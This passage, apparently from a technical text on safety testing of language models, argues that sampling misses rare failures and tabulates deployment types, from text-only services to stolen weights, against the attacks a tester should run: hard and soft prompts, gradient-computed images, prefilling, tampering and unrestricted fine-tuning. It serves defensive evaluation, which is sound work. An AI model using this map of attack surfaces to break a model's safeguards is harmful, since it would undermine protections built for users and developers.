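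Sampling easily misses rare failures. If a model fails on one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding the failure. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. A tester can use soft prompts or activation attacks to learn what the failure might look like, then search for ordinary requests that produce it.

A false positive does less harm here than in a test that decides whether to release a model, because it only produces a lead that comes to nothing. The tester still has to estimate how likely the failure is in normal use, as Hubinger's weighting by probability requires. Otherwise developers may spend their time on strange internal states that never occur.

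The table compares the deployments.

| Deployment | What the attacker can change | Direct test | Cautious estimate | Most important error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Prompt text | Hard prompts, including ones computed on other models | Tampering attacks and helpful-only versions | False negatives in the text search; false positives if the harm is minor |
| Service with image input | Text and pixels | Text, and images that an outsider could find | Images computed with the model's own gradients; soft prompts | False negatives from testing text alone |
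| Service with prefilled replies | Prompt and start of the reply | Hard prompts with various openings | Tampering attacks and helpful-only versions | False negatives from leaving out prefilling |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples and prompts | Fine-tuning through the service, with screening on | Unrestricted fine-tuning | False negatives from trying too few kinds of data |
| Open or stolen weights | Everything | All levels, alone and combined, on a realistic budget | The same attacks on a larger budget | False negatives, because nobody can recall the weights |
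| Partly protected weights | Text, activations and most weights | All attacks on the exposed parts, and attempts to remove the protection | Attacks with access to all the weights | False negatives from excluding attacks by assumption |
| No attacker | Nothing | Samples of normal use | Hard prompts and tampering attacks | False negatives on rare failures |
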